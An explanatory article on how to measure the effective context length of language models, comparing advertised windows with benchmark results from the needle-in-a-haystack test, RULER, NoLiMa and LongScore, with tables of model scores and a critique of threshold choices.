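# Effective context length: measuring how much of its context window a language model can use reliably

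## What does an advertised context window promise?

A language model's context window is the largest amount of text it accepts in one request. Developers advertise this number when they release a model, but it is usually much larger than the model's effective context length, which is the longest input on which the model still does a given task well enough. The difference matters to anyone who relies on a model's answers about a long contract or a large program, because a model that has begun to lose track of its input will normally still reply fluently. Researchers estimate the effective length by testing a model on the same kind of task at different input lengths and recording how its scores fall.

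Models read text as tokens. A token can be a whole word such as "cat", a piece of a longer word, a punctuation mark or a single character. Every model has a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token in Gemini models is about four characters, and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. Pictures and sound use tokens too. Gemini models turn each second of video into 263 tokens, so an hour of video takes about 947,000.

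The window has to hold everything the model works from: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, the current question and, in most systems, the reply. Machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of an application that reserves 1,500 tokens of an 8,192-token window for the answer, which leaves 6,692 for the input. OpenAI's specifications for *GPT-6 Astra* list a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 of input and 128,000 of output. If a request exceeds the window, some services refuse it, while others drop the oldest tokens or replace earlier passages with a summary. A service that drops tokens silently may discard an instruction that everything later depends on.

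### From 8,000 tokens to a million

In mid-2023, the leading models accepted a few thousand tokens. The research group Epoch AI's table of context windows begins that May with Google's PaLM 2 at 8K (K stands for a thousand tokens, M for a million). OpenAI's GPT-4 follows in June at 8K, or 32K in a larger version. By November OpenAI had a 128K version of GPT-4. Google reached 1M with Gemini 1.5 in 2024, and then 2M. *Long context*, a Google guide for developers from that period, equates a million tokens with 50,000 lines of code, eight average-length English novels, or the transcripts of more than 200 podcast episodes.

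Some developers claimed much larger windows. In August 2024 the startup Magic announced a model with a window of 100M tokens, or about 750 novels, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. Meta claimed a 10M-token window for its Llama 4 Scout, according to *The million token models*, a 2026 newsletter article by aicentral.

Epoch AI estimated that the longest context windows grew about thirtyfold a year from mid-2023. At that rate, GPT-4's 32K window would have grown to more than 800M tokens by mid-2026, but the most widely used models have settled at about 1M. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a window of 1M with up to 128K of output, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) lists up to 1M with 64K of output. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, also has a 1M window, according to LLM Reference's *Claude Fable Models by Anthropic*,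 and Gemini 4 Carbon has 1,048,576 tokens (2^20), according to AI Toolbox (2026). The Chinese developer MiniMax released M4 on 4 December, also with a million-token window (TechNode, *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support*, 2026). One current exception is SubQ Savant, which Subquadratic released on 2 December with a 4M window (*Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model*, 2026).

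### Tokens of different sizes

Two million-token windows can hold different amounts of text, because tokenizers can split the same text into very different numbers of tokens. *Needle Threading* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2024) measured the difference on UUIDs, random 32-character identifiers used to label records. A pair of UUIDs took about 50 tokens in OpenAI's GPT-4o and 75 in Gemini 1.5. A million Gemini tokens therefore held roughly 13,300 pairs, which would take about 670,000 tokens in GPT-4o; the paper rounds this to 700,000. Gemini 1.5 Flash's million-token window was nominally nearly eight times as long as GPT-4o's 128K window, but by the paper's rounded figure it held only about five and a half times as many UUIDs.

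Roberts and colleagues counted every input in their experiments with one tokenizer, that of Meta's LLaMA 3.1, because its counts differed so much from Gemini 1.5's on random identifiers. Gemini 1.5 used roughly one token per character on these strings, compared with about one token per four characters of ordinary English. The longest inputs came to 630,000 tokens by LLaMA 3.1's count and about 900,000 by Gemini 1.5's. Random identifiers are an extreme case, and the gap between the two tokenizers may well be smaller on a novel. Any comparison of lengths between two tests, or between two models in one test, depends on which tokenizer the testers used.

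### What a model accepts and what it can use

Raschka distinguishes four meanings of "context length", even when it is counted in one model's own tokens. The configured maximum is the longest sequence that the software running the model will process. The training sequence length is the length of the texts the model learned from. The request length is the number of tokens in one request, including the reply. The effective context length is the range over which the model reliably finds and uses information for a particular task. A developer who advertises a 1M-token window has stated only the configured maximum.

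A model's configured maximum length can be much longer than the sequences it was trained on. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needs some way to represent each token's position, and a common method, rotary position embedding, computes that representation by formula. An engineer can change a setting or rescale the formula to produce values for positions that never occurred in training. The model then runs at the new length without an error message, though it may be poor at finding or combining information at those positions. OpenAI's specifications for GPT-6 Astra include the window, the largest input, the largest output and the prices, but no training length. Subquadratic says it trained Savant directly on sequences of several million tokens. That is better evidence of usable length than a configured maximum alone, though Raschka points out that long training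 sequences do not by themselves teach a model to use every position equally well.

The compute and price of a request depend mostly on its length. A model with a 128K maximum needs only the compute for 2K tokens to process a 2K-token request. OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra and raises the output price by 50% for requests above 272K input tokens.

Products often set a default context length well below the maximum. In October 2026 OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux announced a higher default for GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, the company's coding agent, and in its Work product. It rose from 272K to 500K tokens, and users can set up to 1M by hand, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.1 Sol默认上下文长度从272k提升至500k* (2026). Sottiaux said that, after thorough testing, 500K was the "sweet spot" for the great majority of users. A default has to balance speed and cost against accuracy,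 so it cannot substitute for a measurement of how much context the model can use reliably.

In some cases, users cannot send the advertised amount at all. Android Authority, a technology news site, criticised Google for not making clear that the context window in its Gemini chat app differs from that of the underlying model. A developer also complained on Google's forum, in *Gemini-robotics-er-1.6-preview input token limit doesn't match documentation*, that the documentation for a preview model gave an input limit of 1,048,576 tokens but the service rejected anything above 131,072. This is only one complaint, and perhaps the result of a configuration mistake, but documented limits still need to be checked.

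### The needle-in-a-haystack test

When developers offered evidence that their models could use long inputs, they commonly offered the needle-in-a-haystack test. Greg Kamradt, under the username gkamradt, published the code for it in November 2023 as *Needle In A Haystack*. Developers who repeated the test on OpenAI's forum, in *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, described the steps:

1. Join essays by the investor Paul Graham into one long text. Together they come to more than 120K tokens.
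2. Insert, at a chosen depth, a sentence which has nothing to do with the essays: that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day.
3. Ask the model what the most fun thing to do in San Francisco is, and tell it to answer only from the text.
4. Grade the answer, then repeat at other depths and other lengths.

The result is a grid of text length against the depth of the hidden sentence. *LLM Context Length Testing*, the original chart for the 128K version of GPT-4, shows 100% in most cells and 0% to 85% in the rest. So in 2023 the test could still reveal failures in a leading model.

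Google reported in its guide that Gemini 1.5 Pro found a single sentence hidden in a long text, called the needle, every time up to 530K tokens and more than 99.7% of the time up to 1M. It gave similar figures for clips hidden in long video and audio, and said this near-perfect retrieval made new uses of the model possible. Under limitations, the guide adds that the model is less accurate when there are several needles to find, and that a user who wants 100 separate facts at 99% accuracy would probably have to send 100 requests. This is a major limitation, because few people with a thousand pages to get through want only one sentence from them.

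The test is also easier than its name suggests. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the needle reads "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345" and the question asks for the special magic number for long-context. The question repeats the needle's words, so a model can answer by finding where those words occur. Chroma, which makes a database for AI applications, made the same criticism in 2025. It argued that the test mostly measures literal word matching, yet people take a near-perfect score to mean that a model performs evenly across all kinds of long tasks.

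Hsieh and colleagues checked that assumption by testing 17 models, with claimed context lengths of 32K tokens or more, on 13 synthetic tasks at lengths from 4K to 128K. Besides the needle test, the models had to follow chains of variables that refer to one another, pick out the most frequent words in a long list, and answer questions with the relevant paragraph buried among others. Almost all the models were close to perfect on the plain needle test, but only about half performed satisfactorily on the full set at 32K.

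Roberts and colleagues found something similar with their identifiers when they asked for the values of as many as 25 keys at once. Several models fell below 20% accuracy as the input approached the claimed length, but GPT-4o stayed near-perfect. A claimed length can be an accurate guide to what a model can use, at least for some tasks, but you can't tell from the window size or a needle score which models this applies to.

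Failing a needle test is a bad sign for a model, but passing one rules out only the most basic kind of failure, and only at the lengths tested. APIYI, which resells access to models, advertises GPT-6 Astra with the words "1.05M context, measured", but the measurement is a single needle test on 210,657 tokens, a fifth of the window.

### The score–length curve

A more informative way to describe a model is to test it on one kind of task at several input lengths and record the score at each, which gives a score–length curve. Suppose a tester gives two tasks to a hypothetical model with a claimed length of 128K. One is to find a single hidden fact, and the other is to answer questions that require three scattered facts.

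| Input length | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden fact (% correct) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Three facts combined (% correct) | 94 | 93 | 91 | 86 | 72 | 48 |

The developer of this model could truthfully advertise a 128K window and 99% retrieval at full length. But a user who needs the model to combine three facts and answer correctly at least 85% of the time can rely on it only up to 32K, and one who accepts 70% can go up to 64K. The effective context length is the longest input at which the model still meets the required accuracy, so it depends on both the task and that requirement. The claimed length is the same for every user and only sets the longest input on the accuracy curve.

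Subquadratic has published a score for its model at one input length, the full 4M-token window, where Savant averages 92.6% on the 13 RULER tasks. Because no score can exceed 100%, that average cannot have dropped by more than 7.4 points between the shortest inputs and the longest.

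## How is an effective context length computed?

To compute a single effective length from a score–length curve, a tester has to choose the tasks, the input lengths and the score that counts as good enough. RULER, the set of 13 synthetic tasks introduced above, made one set of these choices standard. Hsieh and colleagues at NVIDIA released it in April 2024 with results for ten models, and the final version that August covers 17. Those models are now old, but developers still report results on the same 13 tasks, as Subquadratic did for Savant in December 2026.

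### Four kinds of task

A program generates every RULER input, so a tester can make a task longer without changing the question. Most of the tasks use random facts, so the model can't answer them from what it learned in training. Hsieh and colleagues group the tasks into four families.

**Retrieval** tasks extend the needle-in-a-haystack test. In one version, the text gives 12345 as the magic number for "long-context" and, elsewhere, 54321 as the one for "large-model". The model has to return the first number and ignore the second, which is a distractor. In the hardest versions, the whole haystack consists of such distractors. Other versions require the model to return four values stored under one key, or the values of four different keys.

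**Multi-hop tracing** uses a task called variable tracking. The text contains the line "VAR X1 = 12345", much later "VAR X2 = X1", and later again "VAR X3 = X2". The model must list every variable that equals 12345, which here means X1, X2 and X3. Searching for the number finds only X1. The task is a simplified version of following a character through a story as the names and pronouns used for them change.

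**Aggregation** tasks require the model to count across the input. In common words extraction, the model reads a long numbered list in which ten words appear 30 times each and all the others appear three times each, and it must name the ten. Longer inputs contain more of the rare words. In frequent words extraction, the text consists of made-up words, and the *k*-th most frequent word's share of the text is proportional to 1/*k*². The most frequent word is a run of dots that the prompt tells the model to ignore, so the model must name the words ranked second, third and fourth. At every length, the fourth makes up about 3.8% of the text and the fifth about 2.4%. Hsieh and colleagues intend both tasks as proxies for summarising.

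**Question answering** takes questions from two public datasets and hides the paragraph with the answer among other paragraphs from the same dataset. For example, the input might contain hundreds of encyclopedia paragraphs, one of which gives the year a bridge opened, followed by a question asking for that year. Questions from SQuAD can be answered from a single paragraph, while those from HotpotQA need facts from more than one. Since the questions are public, a model may already know some of the answers, so this family is a partial exception to the rule about random facts.

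### From answers to a curve

Hsieh and colleagues ran eight open models on 18 versions of these tasks, compared how the scores moved across models and lengths, and dropped five versions that largely duplicated others. Of the remaining 13, eight test retrieval, one tests variable tracking, two test aggregation and two test question answering. The researchers also preferred tasks that most models do reasonably well at 4K, to see whether scores would stay good as the input grew.

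Each model is tested at six context lengths: 4K, 8K, 16K, 32K, 64K and 128K. At each length it gets 500 examples of each task, or 6,500 in all, for a total of 39,000 across the six lengths. The program scores each example by the share of expected items that appear in the model's output, so a model that finds four of five variables gets 80%, and a wrong extra name does not lower its score.

To stop models from refusing or explaining, Hsieh and colleagues end each RULER prompt with the beginning of the answer, such as "The special magic number for long-context mentioned in the provided text is", which the model has only to complete. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, tend not to complete the sentence. *LoongRL* (2025), a paper on training models to reason over long inputs, therefore removes the prefix for such models, lets them write up to 8,192 tokens,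 and scores only what follows the reasoning. As a result, a RULER score for a reasoning model in 2025 and one for GPT-4 in 2024 can come from the same kind of input but quite different answering conditions.

The score at each length is the unweighted mean of the 13 task scores. Eight of the tasks test retrieval, so they make up eight thirteenths of the result, and a collapse on one task can barely show in the mean. *Double-P* (2026), a paper on reducing the computation needed to process long inputs, gives all 13 scores for the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. At 64K the mean is 85.36%, even though frequent words extraction has fallen to 9.5%, from 89.6% at 16K. The eight retrieval scores average 99.2%, variable tracking is at 98.7%, common words extraction is at 86.3%, and the two question-answering scores are 72.5% and 49.0%.

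### The threshold rule

Hsieh and colleagues call a length satisfactory if the mean score there exceeds 85.6%. If *S*(*L*) is the mean of the 13 task scores at input length *L*, the rule is:

> effective length = the largest *L* in {4K, 8K, 16K, 32K, 64K, 128K} for which *S*(*L*) > 85.6%

The 85.6% threshold is the score of the chat version of Llama2-7B at 4K. Hsieh and colleagues say little about why they chose it, except that passing it indicates satisfactory performance. It is a sensible enough reference, because Llama2-7B was a small, widely used open model and 4K was its entire window, so the threshold is roughly what a modest model could do within its context window. The comparison is especially natural for models such as Together's 32K model, which is Llama2-7B extended to eight times its original window. There, the rule tests whether the extended model does as well on a longer input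 as the original did on a short one.

The 85.6% threshold is still arbitrary. Answers don't suddenly become useful at that score, and another small model would have given a different threshold. Hsieh and colleagues use a lower threshold for base models, which haven't had the later training that teaches models to follow instructions. It is 79.4%, the score of the base version of Llama2-7B. As a result, the base model Jamba, which scores 81.2% at 4K, has an effective length of 4K, while the chat model LWM, which scores 82.3% at 4K, has an effective length below 4K.

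Averaging also lets a model pass with a score of zero on one task, since perfect scores on the other twelve would give it 92.3%. With two zeros it could reach at most 84.6% and would fail by one point. A model that is perfect on the retrieval tasks needs to average only about 63% on the remaining five. In the *Double-P* results, Llama-3.1-8B misses the threshold at 64K by only a quarter of a point, even though it fails one task almost completely.

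The published bar of 85.6% also doesn't match the breakdown that Hsieh and colleagues give for Llama2-7B at 4K. The model scored 96.9% on the eight retrieval tasks, 89.7% on variable tracking, 84.8% on the two aggregation tasks and 49.7% on the two question-answering tasks. Weighted by the number of tasks, these scores average 87.2%. The same calculation reproduces GPT-4's published mean, so the weighting seems right. A bar of 87.2% would change some of the headline results. GPT-4 scored 87.0% at 64K, so its effective length would fall from 64K to 32K, as would that of GLM4-9B, an open Chinese model. Phi3-medium, from Microsoft, would drop from 32K to 16K.

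### Reading the results

These are seven of the 17 rows in the final version, with scores in percent.

| Model | Claimed length | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 1M | 96.7 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 | >128K |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 96.6 | 96.3 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 | 64K |
| Llama3.1-70B | 128K | 96.5 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 | 64K |
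| GradientAI's Llama3-70B | 1M | 95.1 | 94.4 | 90.8 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 72.1 | 16K |
| Mistral-v0.2 (7B) | 32K | 93.6 | 91.2 | 87.2 | 75.4 | 49.0 | 13.8 | 16K |
| LWM-7B | 1M | 82.3 | 78.4 | 73.7 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 | <4K |
| Together-7B | 32K | 88.2 | 81.1 | 69.4 | 63.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4K |

The November 2023 version of GPT-4 passes at 64K with 87.0% and fails at 128K with 81.2%, so its effective length is 64K, half of what OpenAI claimed. Its score falls below the passing threshold somewhere between the two tested lengths, but RULER doesn't estimate where and always reports the lower length.

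Meta's Llama3.1-70B has the same claimed and effective lengths as GPT-4. Their scores are close up to 64K, but at 128K GPT-4 scores 81.2% and Llama3.1-70B scores 66.6%, a difference that would matter to anyone using the whole window. Their effective lengths are the same because the rule doesn't count how far a failing score falls below the threshold.

GradientAI extended the context window of Meta's Llama 3 to 1M tokens. The extended model scores well on short inputs but falls to 85.4% at 32K, 0.2 points below the threshold, so its effective length is 16K, about a sixtieth of the claimed length. A slightly higher score at 32K would have doubled that result. Even then, the model could not have used most of its million tokens reliably, since its score was already down to 72.1% at 128K.

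LWM-7B, an open model trained on sequences of up to a million tokens, doesn't pass at any length tested. The entry "<4K" means that it scored below the bar at 4K, the shortest of these lengths, and the test can't show whether it would have passed at 2K. Yet LWM found the single hidden needle every time at all six lengths, and its score fell by a fairly mild 17.3 points from 4K to 128K, compared with 29.9 for Llama3.1-70B. It fails because its score is already too low at 4K. A fixed bar combines how good a model is on short inputs with how much it loses on long ones.

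Of the 17 models, all but Gemini-1.5-Pro were below the bar at their claimed length, or by 128K if the claim was longer.

### The ceiling of the test

Gemini-1.5-Pro scored 94.4% at 128K, only 2.3 points below its score at 4K. Its score stayed above the threshold at every length tested, so the rule can't determine the length at which it would have failed. The entry ">128K" is a lower bound set by the longest length tested. Hsieh and colleagues tested only an eighth of the claimed million tokens, so the effective length could be anywhere from just over 128K to the full 1M.

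*MiniMax-01* (2025), MiniMax's report on an earlier model, extends the RULER scores to 1M tokens. It includes a later version of Gemini-1.5-Pro, which scored 91.7% at 128K, 91.6% at 256K, 86.1% at 512K and 85.0% at 1M. Under the 85.6% rule, that version's effective length is 512K, four times the earlier 128K ceiling and about half of its claimed length. This is only a rough guide to the Gemini model that Hsieh and colleagues tested, because the version is different and the two studies disagree by 2.7 points at 128K. MiniMax's own model, MiniMax-Text-01, still scored 91.0% at 1M, so 1M is again a lower bound on its effective length.

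*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its model of that name, gives scores of 90.0% at 128K and 84.6% at 256K. The model's effective length would be ">128K" on the original grid, but it is 128K when 256K is included. An entry with a "greater than" sign is therefore hard to compare with a plain number, and two models listed as ">128K" may have very different limits.

### Inputs longer than the claimed window

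Most tests stop at the model's context window, but a tester can raise an open model's configured maximum and test longer inputs. Hsieh and colleagues tested all 17 models at all six lengths, including 128K, although six had claimed lengths below 128K. For those six, some of the scores come from inputs longer than the claimed length.

Mistral-v0.2 and Together-7B both have a claimed context length of 32K, but Mistral performs much better beyond it. Mistral's mean score falls from 75.4% at 32K to 49.0% at 64K and 13.8% at 128K, while Together's falls from 63.0% at 32K to zero at both longer lengths. On the easiest retrieval task, which hides a number among repeated filler sentences, Mistral still scores 99.6% at 64K, while Together drops from 100% at 32K to zero at 64K.

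These scores don't change either model's effective length, because Mistral had already failed at 32K and Together at 8K. Effective length is the largest length at which a model passes, so zeros at longer lengths don't affect it. They do lower the averages across lengths that RULER also reports. A model's effective length can also exceed its claimed length. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B has a claimed length of 32K but scored 87.3% at 64K on variable tracking, where the threshold for base models is 58.8%, so Hsieh and colleagues give it an effective length of 64K on that task. None of the 17 models in the main results passed beyond its claimed length on the mean of all 13 tasks.

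Other testers handle long inputs differently. *MiniMax-01* puts a dash where a model has no score, for example for Claude 3.5 Sonnet above 128K, so readers can see that the test was not run. The method in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) is more troublesome. The paper ran RULER at 4K, 16K and 32K, and cut any input longer than a model's window down to fit. It notes that the model can still find the needle if it lies in the part that remains. If needles are spread evenly, a model that sees 8K of a 32K input would see the needle about a quarter of the time. Its score at "32K" would then depend partly on luck and would not measure how well it reads 32K tokens.

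### Curves that dip and recover

The rule implicitly assumes that scores fall steadily as inputs get longer. The mean score over all 13 tasks falls almost steadily, and no model in the main results fails at one length and passes at a longer one. Scores for individual task families are more erratic. Each family has its own bar, the score of the matching Llama2-7B model at 4K, and the table gives three cases in which a curve crosses its bar more than once. The Mixtral row comes from the April 2024 version of the paper by Hsieh and colleagues, and the other rows come from the final version.

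| Model and family | Bar | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Last length that passes | Last length before the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B, retrieval | 96.9 | 98.2 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 95.1 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 16K | 4K |
| Mixtral-8x7B, aggregation | 84.8 | 91.7 | 82.7 | 85.7 | 69.9 | 80.9 | 52.7 | 16K | 4K |
| LongLoRA-7B (base), variable tracking | 58.8 | 92.5 | 87.4 | 73.1 | 56.0 | 69.2 | 0.0 | 64K | 16K |

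In all three cases Hsieh and colleagues report the last length that passes, as their definition literally requires. The stricter reading, which also requires every shorter tested length to pass, gives a quarter of that length each time. Yi-34B's dip is a tenth of a point and may well be sampling error. LongLoRA's recovery of 13 points on 500 examples is probably too large to be sampling error.

The stricter reading is safer for someone deciding how much text to send. A person who learns that a model's effective length is 64K will reasonably assume that 32K is fine, and for LongLoRA on this task it wasn't. The looser reading also requires only one good score at a great length. Under the literal rule, Subquadratic's average of 92.6% at 4M tokens gives Savant an effective length of at least 4M, without any tests on shorter inputs. The stricter reading would require the rest of the curve. A published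 effective length should therefore come with its curve, so that readers can apply either definition.

### Limits that the developers of RULER acknowledge

One limitation that Hsieh and colleagues list is that RULER reports a single score per length and does not break it down by where in the text the answer lies. A model that does well at the beginning and end of its input but badly in the middle can therefore have the same score as one that is mediocre throughout. Kamradt's original needle test did vary the depth, so RULER gave up some detail about position in exchange for harder tasks.

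Hsieh and colleagues also could not check whether the synthetic tasks predict performance on real work, because they had no realistic long tasks that were easy to grade. Variable tracking is meant to stand in for following references, and word counting for summarising. They recommend RULER as a convenient check on behaviour and advise against preferring it to more realistic tests. *HELMET* (2024), a rival benchmark, gives some reason for caution. It compared leading models at 128K and found "unexpected trends" in the RULER scores of the Llama-3.1 family. This probably refers to a pattern that also appears in Hsieh and colleagues' results, where the 8B model scores 77.0% at 128K and the much larger 70B model only 66.6%. It would be surprising if the smaller model were really better at reading long documents.

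RULER is also limited by its choice of tasks. Hsieh and colleagues picked tasks that most models handle well at 4K tokens, so a high score at that length does not show that models have no trouble with short inputs. They cite other work in which performance declined within the first few thousand tokens, a range that RULER's grid hardly covers. Harder versions of their own tasks gave much worse results on short inputs, which they left out. With harder tasks and the same 85.6% threshold, many of the effective lengths in the table would presumably be shorter.

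Finally, they did not systematically study how the scores depend on the wording of the prompt or on fixed settings such as the length of the variable names, though they tried some alternatives early on.

The successor benchmark, *RULERv2*, changes the tasks more than the procedure. The tasks start with plain retrieval and get harder in stages until the model has to solve a problem with what it has found, so a tester can see at which stage a model starts to fail. *RULERv2* tested 31 models, including some with million-token windows, and all of them got worse as the input grew.

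## What baseline should a model be held to?

RULER's threshold of 85.6% is one small model's score on short inputs. Some testers use a different fixed score, others compare each model with its own score on short inputs, and some papers write about an "effective context window" without giving a threshold. The choice of threshold can make the reported length several times longer or shorter, even when the test scores stay the same.

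LWM-7B, an open model, scores below RULER's threshold at every context length. Its score starts fairly low and declines slowly as the context grows.

| Input length | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER score (%) | 82.3 | 78.4 | 73.7 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 |
| Share of its own 4K score (%) | 100 | 95.3 | 89.6 | 84.0 | 82.7 | 79.0 |

Three different rules give this curve three different effective lengths:

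- With RULER's bar of 85.6%, LWM fails even at 4K, so its effective length is below 4K.
- With a fixed bar of 75%, it passes at 8K and fails at 16K, so its effective length is 8K.
- With a bar at 85% of its own 4K score, it needs 0.85 × 82.3 = 70.0%. It passes at 16K and fails at 32K by less than a point, so its effective length is 16K.

The last rule uses the 4K score as its base because RULER's results start there. A true short-input base would come from inputs of a few hundred tokens. If LWM scored 87% at 1K, the passing score would rise to 74.0% and the effective length would drop to 8K. The choice of 85% as the required share of the base score matters just as much. At 80%, LWM would pass at 64K.

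### A fixed score for every model

A fixed bar lets users judge whether a model is good enough for their purpose. Someone who needs nine correct answers out of ten gains little from a model that answers questions about long contracts as well as short ones if it gets a third of the answers wrong on the short ones. It also means the same thing for every model on a given test. Every model with an effective length of 32K on RULER scored above 85.6% at that length.

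However, the result depends heavily on how hard the tasks are for the reference model. On RULER's question-answering tasks, where Hsieh and colleagues set the threshold at Llama2-7B's 49.7%, LWM passes at every length up to 128K. LWM therefore has an effective length below 4K on the whole test but at least 128K on question answering, largely because Llama2-7B scored poorly on those tasks.

Roberts and colleagues also use a fixed bar, 75% accuracy, but they apply it to length and difficulty together. Their inputs are long lists of key-value pairs made of random identifiers. In the easiest task, the model returns the value for one key. In harder versions, it returns the values for several keys, or finds every key that contains a special character such as an asterisk. The hardest versions use threads, in which the value of one pair is the key of another pair elsewhere in the list, and the model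 has to follow the chain to its end.

For each task they measured accuracy at up to 12 input lengths and at several levels of difficulty, such as 1 to 25 keys. They then interpolated between these points to map accuracy, with length on one axis and difficulty on the other, and drew the contour line where accuracy is 75%. The effective length for ten keys is the length at which this line crosses ten keys. In the one-key task, the second axis is the pair's depth in the list. There they took the shortest length anywhere on the line, so that the result holds wherever the pair is.

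They report lengths in characters because tokenizers split random identifiers very differently. These are the results for four of the 17 models they tested, in thousands of characters.

| Model | Context window | One key | Ten keys | Ten keys with a special character | Thread of five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,472 | 315 | 430 | 220 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 309 | 169 | 309 | 121 | 4 |
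| GPT-4o | 214 | 214 | 214 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 214 | 14 | 22 | 34 | 0 |

On the one-key task, Gemini 1.5 Pro could use 315,000 characters and GPT-4o could use 214,000, which were 13% and 100% of their respective windows. The length is more useful than the percentage, because a longer window lowers the percentage even when the usable length is the same. GPT-4o's figure is a lower bound, since its accuracy was still above 75% when its window was full.

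Counting characters makes models with different tokenizers comparable, but the counts still depend on the kind of text. GPT-4o's 128K-token window holds 214,000 characters of random identifiers, about 1.7 per token. It would hold about 500,000 characters of English prose at the usual four per token. So these figures don't show how long a novel GPT-4o can handle.

The zeros in the last column have the same problem as LWM's "below 4K". Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below 75% on five-step threads even in the shortest lists, which shows that the task was too hard for the model but not how longer input affects it.

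### A share of the model's own score

A tester can isolate the effect of length by comparing each model's performance on long inputs with its own performance on short ones. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) does this with a version of the needle-in-a-haystack test designed to be easy on short inputs.

*NoLiMa* largely removes the word matches that make the ordinary needle test easy. Modarressi and colleagues measured the share of the question's words that also occur in the relevant passage. It was about 90% for the original needle test, 57% for RULER's simplest version and only 7% for *NoLiMa*. One needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House," and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version of the question replaces Dresden with the state of Saxony, which adds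 another step. Other pairs rely on common sense, such as a needle about a vegan and a question about who cannot eat fish.

The haystacks consist of short snippets from ten books. Modarressi and colleagues removed sentences with words too similar to those in the questions. They also had a language model flag any passage that might suggest a wrong answer, and one of the researchers checked the flagged passages by hand. At each length, they tested 58 question-needle pairs at 26 positions in five haystacks, for a total of 7,540 tests.

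They compute each model's bar in three steps:

1. Test the model on inputs of 250, 500 and 1K tokens.
2. For each pair of question and needle, keep the best of the three scores. The average of these best scores over all 58 pairs is the model's base score.
3. Multiply the base score by 0.85.

The effective length is the longest input at which the model stays above that bar. The paper's reasoning is that if a model can answer the questions on short inputs, any later decline must come from the length. These scores, in percent, are for five of the 12 models in the paper's March 2025 version.

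| Model | Base score | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | Bar | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 69.7 | 84.4 | 8K |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 94.2 | 87.4 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 59.5 | 42.7 | 82.7 | 2K |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 75.4 | 63.9 | 55.5 | 48.2 | 78.7 | 2K |
| Command R+ | 90.9 | 77.0 | 73.5 | 66.3 | 39.5 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 77.3 | <1K |
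| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 77.6 | 61.7 | 45.7 | 29.8 | 74.4 | 4K |

In *NoLiMa*, GPT-4o did best, with an effective length of 8K, a sixteenth of its claimed 128K. Its score fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32K. Gemini 1.5 Pro had an effective length of 2K, compared with a claimed 2M. At 32K, ten of the 12 models scored less than half of their base score. The abstract of the final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML 2025, gives 11 models instead of ten because that version covers one more model.

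Modarressi and colleagues later added newer models, including Llama 4 and Gemma 3, and ran some tests at 64K and 128K tokens. GPT-4.1 reached an effective length of 16K, twice that of GPT-4o, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached only 2K. Adding distractors, which are sentences that repeat words from the question without answering it, cut GPT-4o's effective length from 8K to 1K.

The base score depends a lot on which inputs count as short. Command R+ misses its bar at 1K by 0.3 points, so its effective length is below 1K. If its 1K score of 77.0% were the base, the bar would be 65.5%, and the model would pass up to 4K. That base would hide the accuracy Command R+ had already lost by 1K, which was much of it. LWM's 16K result on RULER could hide a similar loss before 4K. The best-of-three rule has the opposite effect. It can only raise the base above an ordinary average, so a model with erratic scores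 on short inputs gets a stricter bar.

### LongScore and the ranking of models

LongScore, a measure that Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *100-LongBench*, also compares a model with itself, but it has no pass mark. It gives the relative change in score at each length. If *S*(*L*) is the score at input length *L* and *B* is the base score, then:

> LongScore at *L* = (*S*(*L*) − *B*) / *B*

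A model that scores 80% on short inputs and 60% at 64K tokens has a LongScore of −25% at 64K. *NoLiMa*'s threshold of 85% of the base score is equivalent to a LongScore of −15%.

Yang and colleagues use the average of a model's scores at 2K, 4K and 6K tokens as its baseline, because developers typically trained the models on sequences of 4K or 8K before extending them. Their benchmark has eight tasks, such as finding a passage or summarising a document. They lengthen each input with similar documents and leave out questions that a model can answer without the text. The averages in this table cover lengths from 8K to 128K.

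| Model | Base score (%) | Average score (%) | Average LongScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8 |

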